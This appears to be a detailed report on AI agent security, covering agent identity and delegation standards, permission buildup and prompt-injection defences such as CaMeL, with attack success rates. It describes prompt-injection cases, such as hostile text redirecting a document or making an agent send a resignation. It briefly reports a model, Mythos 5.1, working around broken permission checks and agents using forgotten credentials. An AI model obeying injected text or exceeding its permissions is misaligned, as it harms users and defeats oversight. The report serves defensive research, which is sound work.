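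Anthropic's experience with biology supports this. One researcher in a country where the company doesn't offer Claude spent weeks using it to plan experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models restricted this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins that could become either medicines or poisons, and the filters let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

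## With whose authority does an AI agent act?

Filters and identity checks control what people can get from a model. A model working as an agent also uses other organisations' services, and each service has to accept or refuse its requests. In the earlier example, the engineer's agent used her permissions to email her colleague. The mail server would have recorded her as the sender, with nothing to show that a model wrote the message.

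OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, have made this an everyday question. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. A dot has its own computer, keeps working between conversations and acts through the accounts its user connects. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The shop then has to work out whether the request comes from a customer, a customer's software or a fraudster.

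### Why ordinary accounts fit agents badly

Most account systems expect either a person who clicks buttons or a program that repeats fixed steps. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards group OpenID Foundation, points out that a click is a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead start from a forwarded email thread, or a photo of an invoice and a spoken instruction. It has to infer both the task and how much authority the user meant to give. It chooses its steps as it goes, so the same instruction may lead it to different services on different days.

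Agents also differ in whom they act for. A dot acts for one person, while businesses can build ChatGPT workspace agents for their staff. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, these agents use either the account of whoever runs them or a shared account that belongs to the agent. With a shared account, an employee may get answers drawn from files they could not open themselves, so OpenAI recommends limiting the account to what the agent needs. The OpenID paper suggests matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, but those people may have different permissions, as when a manager and an intern read the same answer in a group chat. South found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions.

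The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it the user's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agent identity, calls this a common pattern, although security professionals have long advised against sharing passwords. The agent then has all of the user's permissions, and the service can't distinguish it from the user. An agent that runs on the user's computer under the user's account creates the same problem.

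Agents that operate a web browser are especially hard to identify. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for one such agent, says that the agent pauses when a site requires a login so that the user can sign in. This keeps the password out of the conversation, but the agent then continues in the user's session, and the website may be unable to tell the agent from the user. If a customer later denies ordering forty chairs, the shop's log could look the same whether the customer is lying, the agent misunderstood, or a thief has the password.

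### How delegation works

Many services already let users share limited access without sharing a password. They use OAuth, a standard under which a user can, for example, let a calendar application read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds a standard way to confirm who the user is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending both standards to agents. Under their scheme, the television refund could work like this:

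1. **Sign-in.** The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who people are. The provider issues an ID token, which is a signed statement about the user.
2. **Registration.** The user registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets an ID token of its own. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background.
3. **Grant.** The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and sets limits, such as refund requests to this shop until Friday.
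4. **Request.** The agent presents the token to the shop.
5. **Check.** The shop verifies the signatures, then checks that the token covers this request and that it has not expired or been revoked.
6. **Record.** The shop logs that this agent acted for this user.

Most of what is new is in the second and third steps. An ordinary OAuth token may identify the application the user approved, but not the particular agent or what it is. The last step works only if the token names both the user and the agent. The OpenID paper notes that a common token format already has a field for the "actor", separate from the user. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* says that the company logs all app calls for compliance. This gives a business customer a record, but the shop still needs its own.

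With delegation, the shop's software can enforce the limits. South and colleagues compare two ways of buying a flight. A user could give the agent a credit card number and trust the model to stay within a budget. Or the booking site could store the card and refuse any payment above the limit. That limit would hold even if hostile text on a web page misdirected the agent, though such text could still make the agent misuse whatever the token allows.

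A token can also include information about what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a doctor. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the patient's record, including a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credentials had included its limits, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

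### What one credential can open

Many developers skip all this and give the agent an API key or a long-lived token, because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. Anyone who obtains either can use it. NIST warns that agents carry such credentials across networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen token. Services can also require the sender to prove they hold a matching secret key, so that a copied token is useless on its own. NIST says that short-lived, tightly limited tokens are possible with today's standards.

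One incident illustrates the danger, although it involved ordinary backup software and not an AI agent. *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* (Fernando, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 someone used the credential of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup app to sign in to customers' Microsoft tenants, the separate areas that hold each organisation's accounts and data. The security company Huntress confirmed 173 affected tenants.

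According to Fernando, most companies that sell online software use one app and one credential to connect to all their customers. A company that sells agents could easily do the same, and its credential might then give access to mail, documents and payment systems at every customer. Separate credentials would limit the damage if one were stolen, but a supplier that kept them all in one place might still have them all stolen at once. Customers can do little about this choice, because the supplier holds the credential.

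### When one agent hires another

Suppose a user asks a dot to arrange a trip. The dot passes the job to a travel company's agent, which asks a payment agent to pay the hotel. The hotel wants to know who the user is, what limits they set and which agents passed the request along. How much of this it can find out depends on how the user's authority was passed from one agent to the next.

| Method | What the hotel can see | Main problem |
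|---|---|---|
| The dot shares its own token | The user and the dot | Later agents get all the dot's permissions, and the log names the wrong agent |
| Each agent uses its own login | The payment agent | The user's identity and limits disappear |
| Each agent gets a narrower token that records the chain | The user, every agent and the remaining limits | Every service involved has to support the same standard |

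Even with a single agent, information about who is acting can be lost when the agent uses a tool. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. Under MCP, the agent's software connects to an MCP server, which connects to the tool, such as a customer database. According to the OpenID paper, the protocol's authorisation rules in October 2025 covered only the first connection. The server had to log in to the database separately, often with custom code, so the database might receive the server's credentials and nothing about the agent or the user.

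For permissions such as access to files, a safe chain follows a simple rule, in which no agent can pass on more than it received:

user's permissions ⊇ first agent's ⊇ second agent's ⊇ third agent's

The rule is not enough for money. If a user allows $500 and the first agent hires three others with a limit of $500 each, every agent obeys the rule, but together they can spend $1,500. Someone has to keep a running total and check before each payment that

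amount spent + amount reserved + new payment ≤ $500.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks the agent's authority against the organisation's current records at each transaction. It then reserves the amount against both a single-payment limit and a total limit, and only after that issues a single-use credential. The drawback is that an agent can't pay for anything while those records are unavailable.

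Technology and payment companies have also produced protocols for purchases. Google's limits the user's signed authorisation to the exact contents of a transaction, so an agent cannot reuse approval for one hotel to book another. Visa's lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. Purchases are probably among the easier cases, because they have a price, a seller and a list of items, whereas nobody can describe a task like "keep my inbox under control" so exactly.

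### Which of these are in use

OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP are all widely used, and in 2025 South considered MCP the leading way to connect agents to tools. MCP's first version had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth, but the protocol still let any program register itself automatically. This made new agents easy to connect, but it also created large numbers of anonymous ones, with no developer or organisation to hold responsible. One proposed remedy is for each program to publish its details at a web address, where servers can check them.

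MCP servers can also request more information from the user through the agent, a feature called elicitation. A server could use it to request a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. According to NIST, the protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. The OpenID paper describes an extension that sends the user to a trusted web page instead, so the password never passes through the agent's software.

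The other main efforts were less advanced. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) sets out a standard format for an agent's identity and for chains of delegation.

| Effort | What it adds for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Limited access without a shared password | Widely used, but designed for ordinary applications |
| MCP's authorisation rules | OAuth between agents and tool servers | In use, with gaps beyond the server as of October 2025 |
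| Microsoft's and Okta's agent identities | Approval and auditing of agents, much as for staff | On sale or being introduced in late 2025, with limited compatibility |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | A signed link between user, agent and limits | Proposal |
| OIDC-A | A common record of delegation chains | Proposal |
| NIST's agent identity project | A practical guide with a tested example | Gathering comments |

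NIST's project began with a concept paper in February 2026. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask questions, such as how an agent can prove that it has authority for a specific action. They received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of these and still invites comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

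The project will start with agents inside organisations, where the employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, including a customer's agent that asks a shop for a refund. NIST considers consumer services harder because they have almost no control over how an agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user.

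South concluded in 2025 that existing standards work well when an agent uses services under common control while its user is present, but may fall short when it crosses between organisations or keeps working after the user has gone. Dots can do both, so consumers are now getting agents that can work in the conditions the standards handle least well. Mackoul (2026) reports in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* that the unsolved problems listed by the Computing Community Consortium, which represents US computing researchers, include how to delegate credentials to an agent and how to decide who is accountable when security fails.

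### Why nobody knows which permissions to grant

Least privilege requires someone to know in advance what access a task needs. A payroll program does the same things every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent asked to find out why an internet bill went up might need the user's email, bank account or service provider's website, and which of these may not be clear until it has started. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable", but do not offer an answer.

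Suppose an agent could use 20 permissions, each task needs three of them, and the user gives it 30 tasks a day. The user can either grant all 20 at the start, which leaves 17 unnecessary for any given task, or have the agent ask every time, which means 90 requests a day.

Most people would prefer an agent that asks once and remembers the answer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes roughly this experience during launch week. His dot began with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for more as his tasks required. He could also let it use his Mac, including its files and applications. He found the requests well paced and grew comfortable letting the dot do more.

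But permissions that an agent keeps soon add up. If the three permissions for each task in the example are random, the share that the agent still lacks after n tasks is

(17/20)ⁿ.

After ten tasks the agent would have about 16 of the 20 permissions, and by the end of the first day it would have nearly all of them. Real tasks are more repetitive, so it would gain permissions more slowly, but it would keep them until someone deliberately removed them. Permissions that expired after each task would prevent this buildup but bring back the 90 requests.

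Changing an app's permissions in ChatGPT does not revoke the access that the user has already granted to an outside account, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The permissions determine when ChatGPT asks the user before doing something. To remove the access, the user has to disconnect the account. Limits on what an app can do directly may not cover copies of its data that ChatGPT has already synchronised. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that to find out what a workspace agent can read, a company has to combine the permissions in the original system, the limits on each app, the connections that its administrator has enabled and the choice of whose account the agent uses.

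South and colleagues distinguish limiting what an agent can reach from limiting what it may do. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder and change nothing in it. A rule that an agent may "draft a financial report" is much harder to express as a list of permitted operations. Users can easily write such a rule in plain language, but a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently than the user intended. The researchers therefore propose translating plain instructions into formal rules that people can inspect and ordinary software can enforce. This would make mistakes easier to find, though a user who could not have written the formal rule may not notice that it is wrong.

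Some risks come from combining information. A director's calendar and a company's travel bookings may each be fairly harmless, but an agent that reads both could work out that the company is planning a takeover. A permission system that considers each source separately would miss this risk. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined, and whether its user should be allowed to see the result.

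NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use tools nobody expected and delete entire datasets. Even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Anthropic saw something similar when its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks.

OpenAI advises people who use its browser agent to enable only the apps needed for the current task, and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything." This advice is sound but hard to apply to Dots, which OpenAI sells as assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before anyone asks. Such an agent often has no current task that its user could use to decide which permissions it needs.

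### Approving without reading

When nobody can set the right permissions in advance, the usual fallback is to ask the user when the agent is about to act. Depending on the app and account, ChatGPT may let users choose whether it asks before every action, asks only before making changes, approves low-risk actions automatically, or approves everything. Users can't make the last setting a general default, but they may be able to choose it for a particular app. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something may need more review.

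South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without properly reviewing the request. NIST compares it with an attack on logins, in which someone who has stolen a password sends repeated sign-in requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. An agent that asks for permission too often can get its user into the same habit of approving requests, even when there is no attacker. NIST gives no figures for how often people approve agents' requests unread, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but the login attacks make the problem credible.

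Asking the user to approve fewer requests can give better protection. Suppose that one of the 90 daily requests in the example is harmful and that the user reads one in ten carefully. The user has a 10% chance of catching it. If software instead approves the low-risk requests and passes on only the five it rates most dangerous, the user can read them all. If the software identifies harmful requests 80% of the time, the chance of catching this one rises to 80%. Protection then depends more on the software's accuracy than on the user's attention, and the user never sees the harmful requests that the software approves.

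Other methods change when the user decides. The OpenID paper describes a standard that sends a request and an explanation to the user's phone while the agent continues other work. This suits an agent that runs overnight, but it does not reduce the number of requests. NIST mentions systems where the user approves a plan at the start. This works well until the agent meets something unexpected, such as a shop that has changed its refund procedure, and has to ask again or give up. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts.

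In companies, the person who decides how often an agent asks for approval may not be the person whose account it uses. OpenAI's workspace agents ask before every change by default, but for some apps the agent's builder can set this to "Never ask". If the agent runs with each employee's own account, it can then make changes in an employee's name without asking them, because a colleague chose that setting.

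## Can an agent be built so that hostile text cannot use its permissions?

An agent can misuse its permissions even when its user has set them sensibly and every service checks them. Suppose an assistant may read its user's email and send replies. A stranger sends the user a message that includes an instruction for AI assistants, and the assistant follows it. The mail server receives a valid request from an authorised agent and carries it out. The stranger has used the user's permissions without stealing a password or forging a token.

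Computer security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C applies the term to prompt injection. Developers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage.

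### Why a model has no built-in boundary

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites that query their databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

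A language model has no separate place for instructions and data. The software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV, the model receives it in the same form as the recruiter's instructions. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, and train the model to disregard instructions between the marks. This makes attacks harder, but training does not guarantee that the model will disregard those instructions.

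Defences therefore fall into two broad groups. Some use training or filters to make the model ignore hostile text most of the time. Others are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey such text, and they restrict what can happen when it does.

### Making the model harder to fool

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains its web browser's agent. OpenAI built an automated attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders did. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and gave the new version to all users of the browser.

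Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) describes two kinds of filter that Anthropic uses in addition to training. Probes scan web pages and emails for likely attacks as Claude reads them, and a classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's current test, without the filters, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the newer Opus 5. With both filters, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

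These results depend heavily on which attacks the test uses. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate was a large improvement but still a meaningful risk. The current test uses stronger attacks from professional testers, and 16.7% of them succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available that November. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but if the true success rate were 2%, that many independent trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time.

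The security company Gray Swan runs a broader test that allows comparison between developers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the results as of July:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
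| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this test. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others and that the averages may hide these weak spots.

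A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attack is easy to repeat. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so if someone sent the same kind of message to a million equally resistant assistants, about 2,000 would obey it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many defences do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than fixed tests suggest, although some that restrict the agent's actions remain effective.

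### How CaMeL sends a file

The best-known design for restricting an agent's actions is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends a two-model arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed two years earlier. Willison explains it with an example from the CaMeL paper, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

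Suppose an outsider has added a stray instruction to the notes, intended to send the document elsewhere. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. **Plan.** A planning model receives only the user's words and writes a short program. It never reads the notes, so nothing in them can change the program.
2. **Reading.** A second model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if the stray instruction fools it.
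3. **Labels.** The software that runs the program, called an interpreter, labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. An address that came from the notes keeps that label wherever the program uses it.
4. **Check.** Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a written rule to the labels. It can send the document, refuse, or ask the user.

In simplified form, the planning model's program looks like this:

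```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = read(notes, "Bob's email address")
name     = read(notes, "document Bob asked for")
document = fetch(name)
send(document, address)
```

The stray instruction cannot add a sixth line to the program. At worst, it makes the reading model return the outsider's address instead of Bob's. In Willison's original arrangement, the program would then send the document to the outsider. CaMeL's interpreter, however, detects that the address came from the notes and that no rule allows the outsider to receive the document.

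Labels also have to survive when a program combines information. A cautious rule keeps every source but only the readers that both pieces have in common:

sources(A and B together) = sources(A) ∪ sources(B)

readers(A and B together) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

If Bob is allowed to read the sales figures but not the salaries, he must not receive a summary of both. An ordinary sandbox does not enforce this rule, because it only restricts which systems a program can reach. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email that contains confidential data.

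Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so it has the same label as the outsider's. CaMeL can send the document without asking the user only if another source confirms the address, such as the user's list of approved contacts. Otherwise it has to ask in both cases, and the protection depends on the user noticing the wrong address.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a message's contents are correct. The stray instruction could still make the reading model choose the wrong document, and CaMeL would send it if Bob was allowed to have it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email, though not the recipient. A fixed plan doesn't help either if the user has unknowingly pasted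 hostile text into the request, because the planning model treats the whole request as the user's.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself. The split does have a privacy advantage, because the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. If it does, the company that provides the planning model never receives the user's emails or files.

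### What the guarantee costs

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) counts 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker goal and records whether the agent completes the task and whether the attack succeeds.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports such a test of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let a small proportion of attacks through. CaMeL completed about the same share of tasks with attacks present (31%), so nearly all of the lost usefulness came from its design.

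Other researchers describe a much smaller drop in task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) agrees that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but says it keeps "comparable task performance". The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run their comparison, and they had an interest in showing that their own design was more useful. The number of tasks CaMeL completes also depends on how well its planning model writes programs. The evidence that CaMeL stops attacks is therefore much stronger than any single estimate of how much it reduces task completion.

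Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the tasks it fails to complete depends on how much harm an attack could do. Suppose each completed task is worth $5 and each successful attack costs $50,000. At the rates reported in the SecureClaw paper, CaMeL would complete about 31 fewer tasks in every 100 than SecureClaw, a loss of $155. Preventing attacks would make up for that loss if SecureClaw let through more than about three attacks per 100,000 tasks. A company whose agents pay invoices might reasonably expect more attacks than that. If an agent only sorts recipes, a successful attack would do almost no harm, and the less restrictive design would be better.

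### Narrower agents and looser rules

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, suggest limiting what agents can do so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful effects. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model can read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Hostile text in a file could still cause that file to be wrongly included, but it could not make the agent open other files or email anyone else.

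A customer service chatbot can be restricted further. It can choose from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order, and never read the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten applications, but they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models.

Other researchers have kept agents general and relaxed the rules. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one design that lets an agent process untrusted data freely and blocks only certain dangerous destinations. In another, a second model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, so the user doesn't have to, but an error by that model could leave a gap in the rules. SecureClaw lets the agent read the result of each action before choosing the next, as most agents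 already do. This probably helps explain why it completed more tasks.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, instead try to waste less work on plans that CaMeL would eventually stop. CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so an agent may spend an hour on a task and fail at the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts. For example, a company may require its security team to approve any step that disconnects a computer from the network:

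at every point in the plan: disconnected(computer) ⇒ approved(computer)

The software maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can add the missing approval step. This check can also express rules that are hard to state in CaMeL, such as a requirement that the agent eventually close every ticket it opens. It sometimes rejects safe plans because some of the mapped paths would never occur in practice. It cannot replace the check at the moment of sending, because the address is unknown until the agent has read the notes.

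*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that applying CaMeL to individual agents substantially reduced the number of tasks they completed, and that extending the protection across a group of agents that divided the work generally reduced it a little more.

### Agents that use a screen

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. They normally look at the screen after every action to decide what to do next, but a planning model in CaMeL must not do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. The plan might cover what to do if the browser is already open or a website shows a cookie notice.

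An average plan for using a screen had 213 lines and about 40 branch points, compared with 52 lines and about four branch points for an average AgentDojo plan. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but this figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same 109 tasks, the system completed 28% on the first attempt. Retrying may be acceptable for changing a font, but it could produce several bookings if the task is to book a flight.

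The planning model mattered much more than the model operating the screen. The system completed 65% to 68% of another set of tasks within five attempts, whichever of three screen models it used. In a comparison of nine planning models on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most, with 12. The design may therefore reduce task completion less as planning models improve, and text on the screen would still be unable to add actions to the plan.

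Microsoft's Fides is more flexible because its planning model chooses one action at a time, while what the tools return stays hidden. Foerster and colleagues found that it completed about as many tasks within five attempts as their version of CaMeL. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL, because the planning model reprocessed the whole history at every step.

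Neither version fully protects an agent that uses a screen. Rules are harder to write for clicks than for sending email, because a click can log in, delete a file or buy something, depending on what is under the pointer. False information on the screen can also make the agent follow a branch of the plan that the planning model wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks against this, but neither stopped it reliably.

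### When the instructions are in the data

Planning first does not work when the data determine the steps. A user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document, follow the installation guide on a website, or do whatever a customer's email requires. A planning model cannot write a program for the tasks on the list without reading it, but if it does read the list, anyone who can edit the document can direct the agent. A hostile entry may look no different from a genuine one, because the user has in effect asked the agent to obey the document.

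Foerster and colleagues think many tasks depend less on the data than they appear to, because routines such as closing a notice or recovering from a failed click are predictable. This helps with unexpected obstacles on the way to a known goal, but not when the agent has to read the document to learn the goal.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users didn't name an action and let the content the agent read determine what it did. Specific instructions are therefore safer, but many people want an assistant like OpenAI's Dots so that they don't have to specify every step.

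For these tasks, a developer can still reduce the agent's permissions according to whose text it is reading. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which amounts to

permissions while reading = agent's permissions ∩ author's permissions.

For example, a support agent could look up a customer's order, but nobody else's, while reading that customer's email, and could use almost none of its tools while reading a message from a stranger. This rule depends on knowing who wrote the text, which is difficult when senders forge addresses or several people edit the same document.

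Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) discusses a simpler restriction, which is to keep an agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is especially dangerous, but removing any one prevents a stranger's message from making it send private data out. For example, an email assistant could be limited to approved addresses. This would suit internal mail, but not a sales team that needs to answer new customers.

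OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes a similar approach. It compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe a dishonest caller. The employer caps refunds, which limits the loss whether or not the employee notices the lie. ChatGPT checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, asks the user or blocks the transfer.

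### Can the problem be solved or only contained?

David C, who wrote the NCSC post, thinks there is a good chance that developers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. The post advises them to put restrictions outside the model, be wary of products that claim to stop the attacks, and watch for failed tool calls, which may show that someone is still refining an attack. David C suggests that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

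The main developers largely agree that the problem remains open. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. In its March 2026 guidance, the company said that filtering inputs was not enough and that fully developed attacks usually got past filters. Debenedetti and colleagues write in their own paper that CaMeL has not solved prompt injection.

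Anthropic said in November 2025 that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection, and it still calls the problem "a moving target" after the zero scores for Opus 5. But it was confident enough in its safeguards to let Claude act in the browser without asking for approval each time. Its classifier has to judge whether an action matches the user's request, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. Anthropic has in effect judged the remaining risk acceptable for ordinary paying customers.

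The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, recommends combining detection with fixed restrictions, arguing that agent security should not rely on detection alone and that fixed restrictions by themselves may make agents too limited. This is a reasonable policy for a general product, where missed attacks and unfinished tasks are both problems. It also means that most users will have agents with some protections that always apply and others that only usually work, and they may not be able to tell them apart.

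Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, thinks such attacks are impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific ones. One reader replied that the paper behind the first claim was about jailbreaks, and that a future kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. David C's argument is also about current language models, so neither it nor Schneier's view rules out a better design.

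According to David C, SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches and data leaks pushed developers towards safer defaults. Website developers could solve the problem with a known fix, but there is no complete fix for general-purpose agents, though their developers can adopt parts of CaMeL today.

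## What slows the work apart from the technical problems?

Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but developers and their customers already have cheap remedies for some other weaknesses. Anthropic's latest filters add about 1% to the cost of running a model, and current standards allow short-lived tokens for agents. If organisations are slow to adopt such measures, technical difficulty is probably not the main reason. Weak incentives, poor measurement, secrecy, divided responsibility and lack of money could each explain some of the delay.

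### Who pays and who benefits

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, assume that a company adopts a defence only if it costs less than the loss the company expects from the attack. With AI, much of the loss may fall on other people. Suppose a control costs a developer $20 million a year in lost sales and extra staff, and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. If an incident would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the control is worth

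to the developer: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

to everyone together: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million.

The developer would lose money on the control, although the benefit to society is five times the cost.

Recent break-ins in South Korea show that misuse of an AI model can harm organizations that had no part in building it. Within a few days in late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of the country's largest banks, which had to deal with the damage. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made AI penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

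Customers don't seem to reward security much either. The two committees studied why American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, and found that the main reasons were cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the best. Security was not among them. The committees obtained documents and briefings from only three companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor) and were already worried about Chinese models when they began, but these companies are sophisticated buyers.

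The developers' behaviour fits the theory only partly. Some of the fastest improvements have protected their own property. OpenAI took only two months to close most of the leaks of hidden reasoning that its tests had found, and Anthropic gave up revenue to turn copiers away. But Anthropic also released Fable 5 with filters that blocked nearly all biology questions, and these annoyed customers while mainly benefiting the public.

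Fear of government action may explain some of this restraint. Because of the export controls of June 2026, a jailbreak that might have done Anthropic very little harm did a lot. Incentives are therefore an obstacle, especially to preventing misuse, but governments can change them quickly.

### Why there is no agreed score

Testers can rate a safe by how many minutes it resists experts with specified tools. Buyers can use the rating to compare safes, and insurers can use it to set premiums. AI systems have no comparable rating. RAND's security levels come closest for model weights, but they rest mostly on expert judgement.

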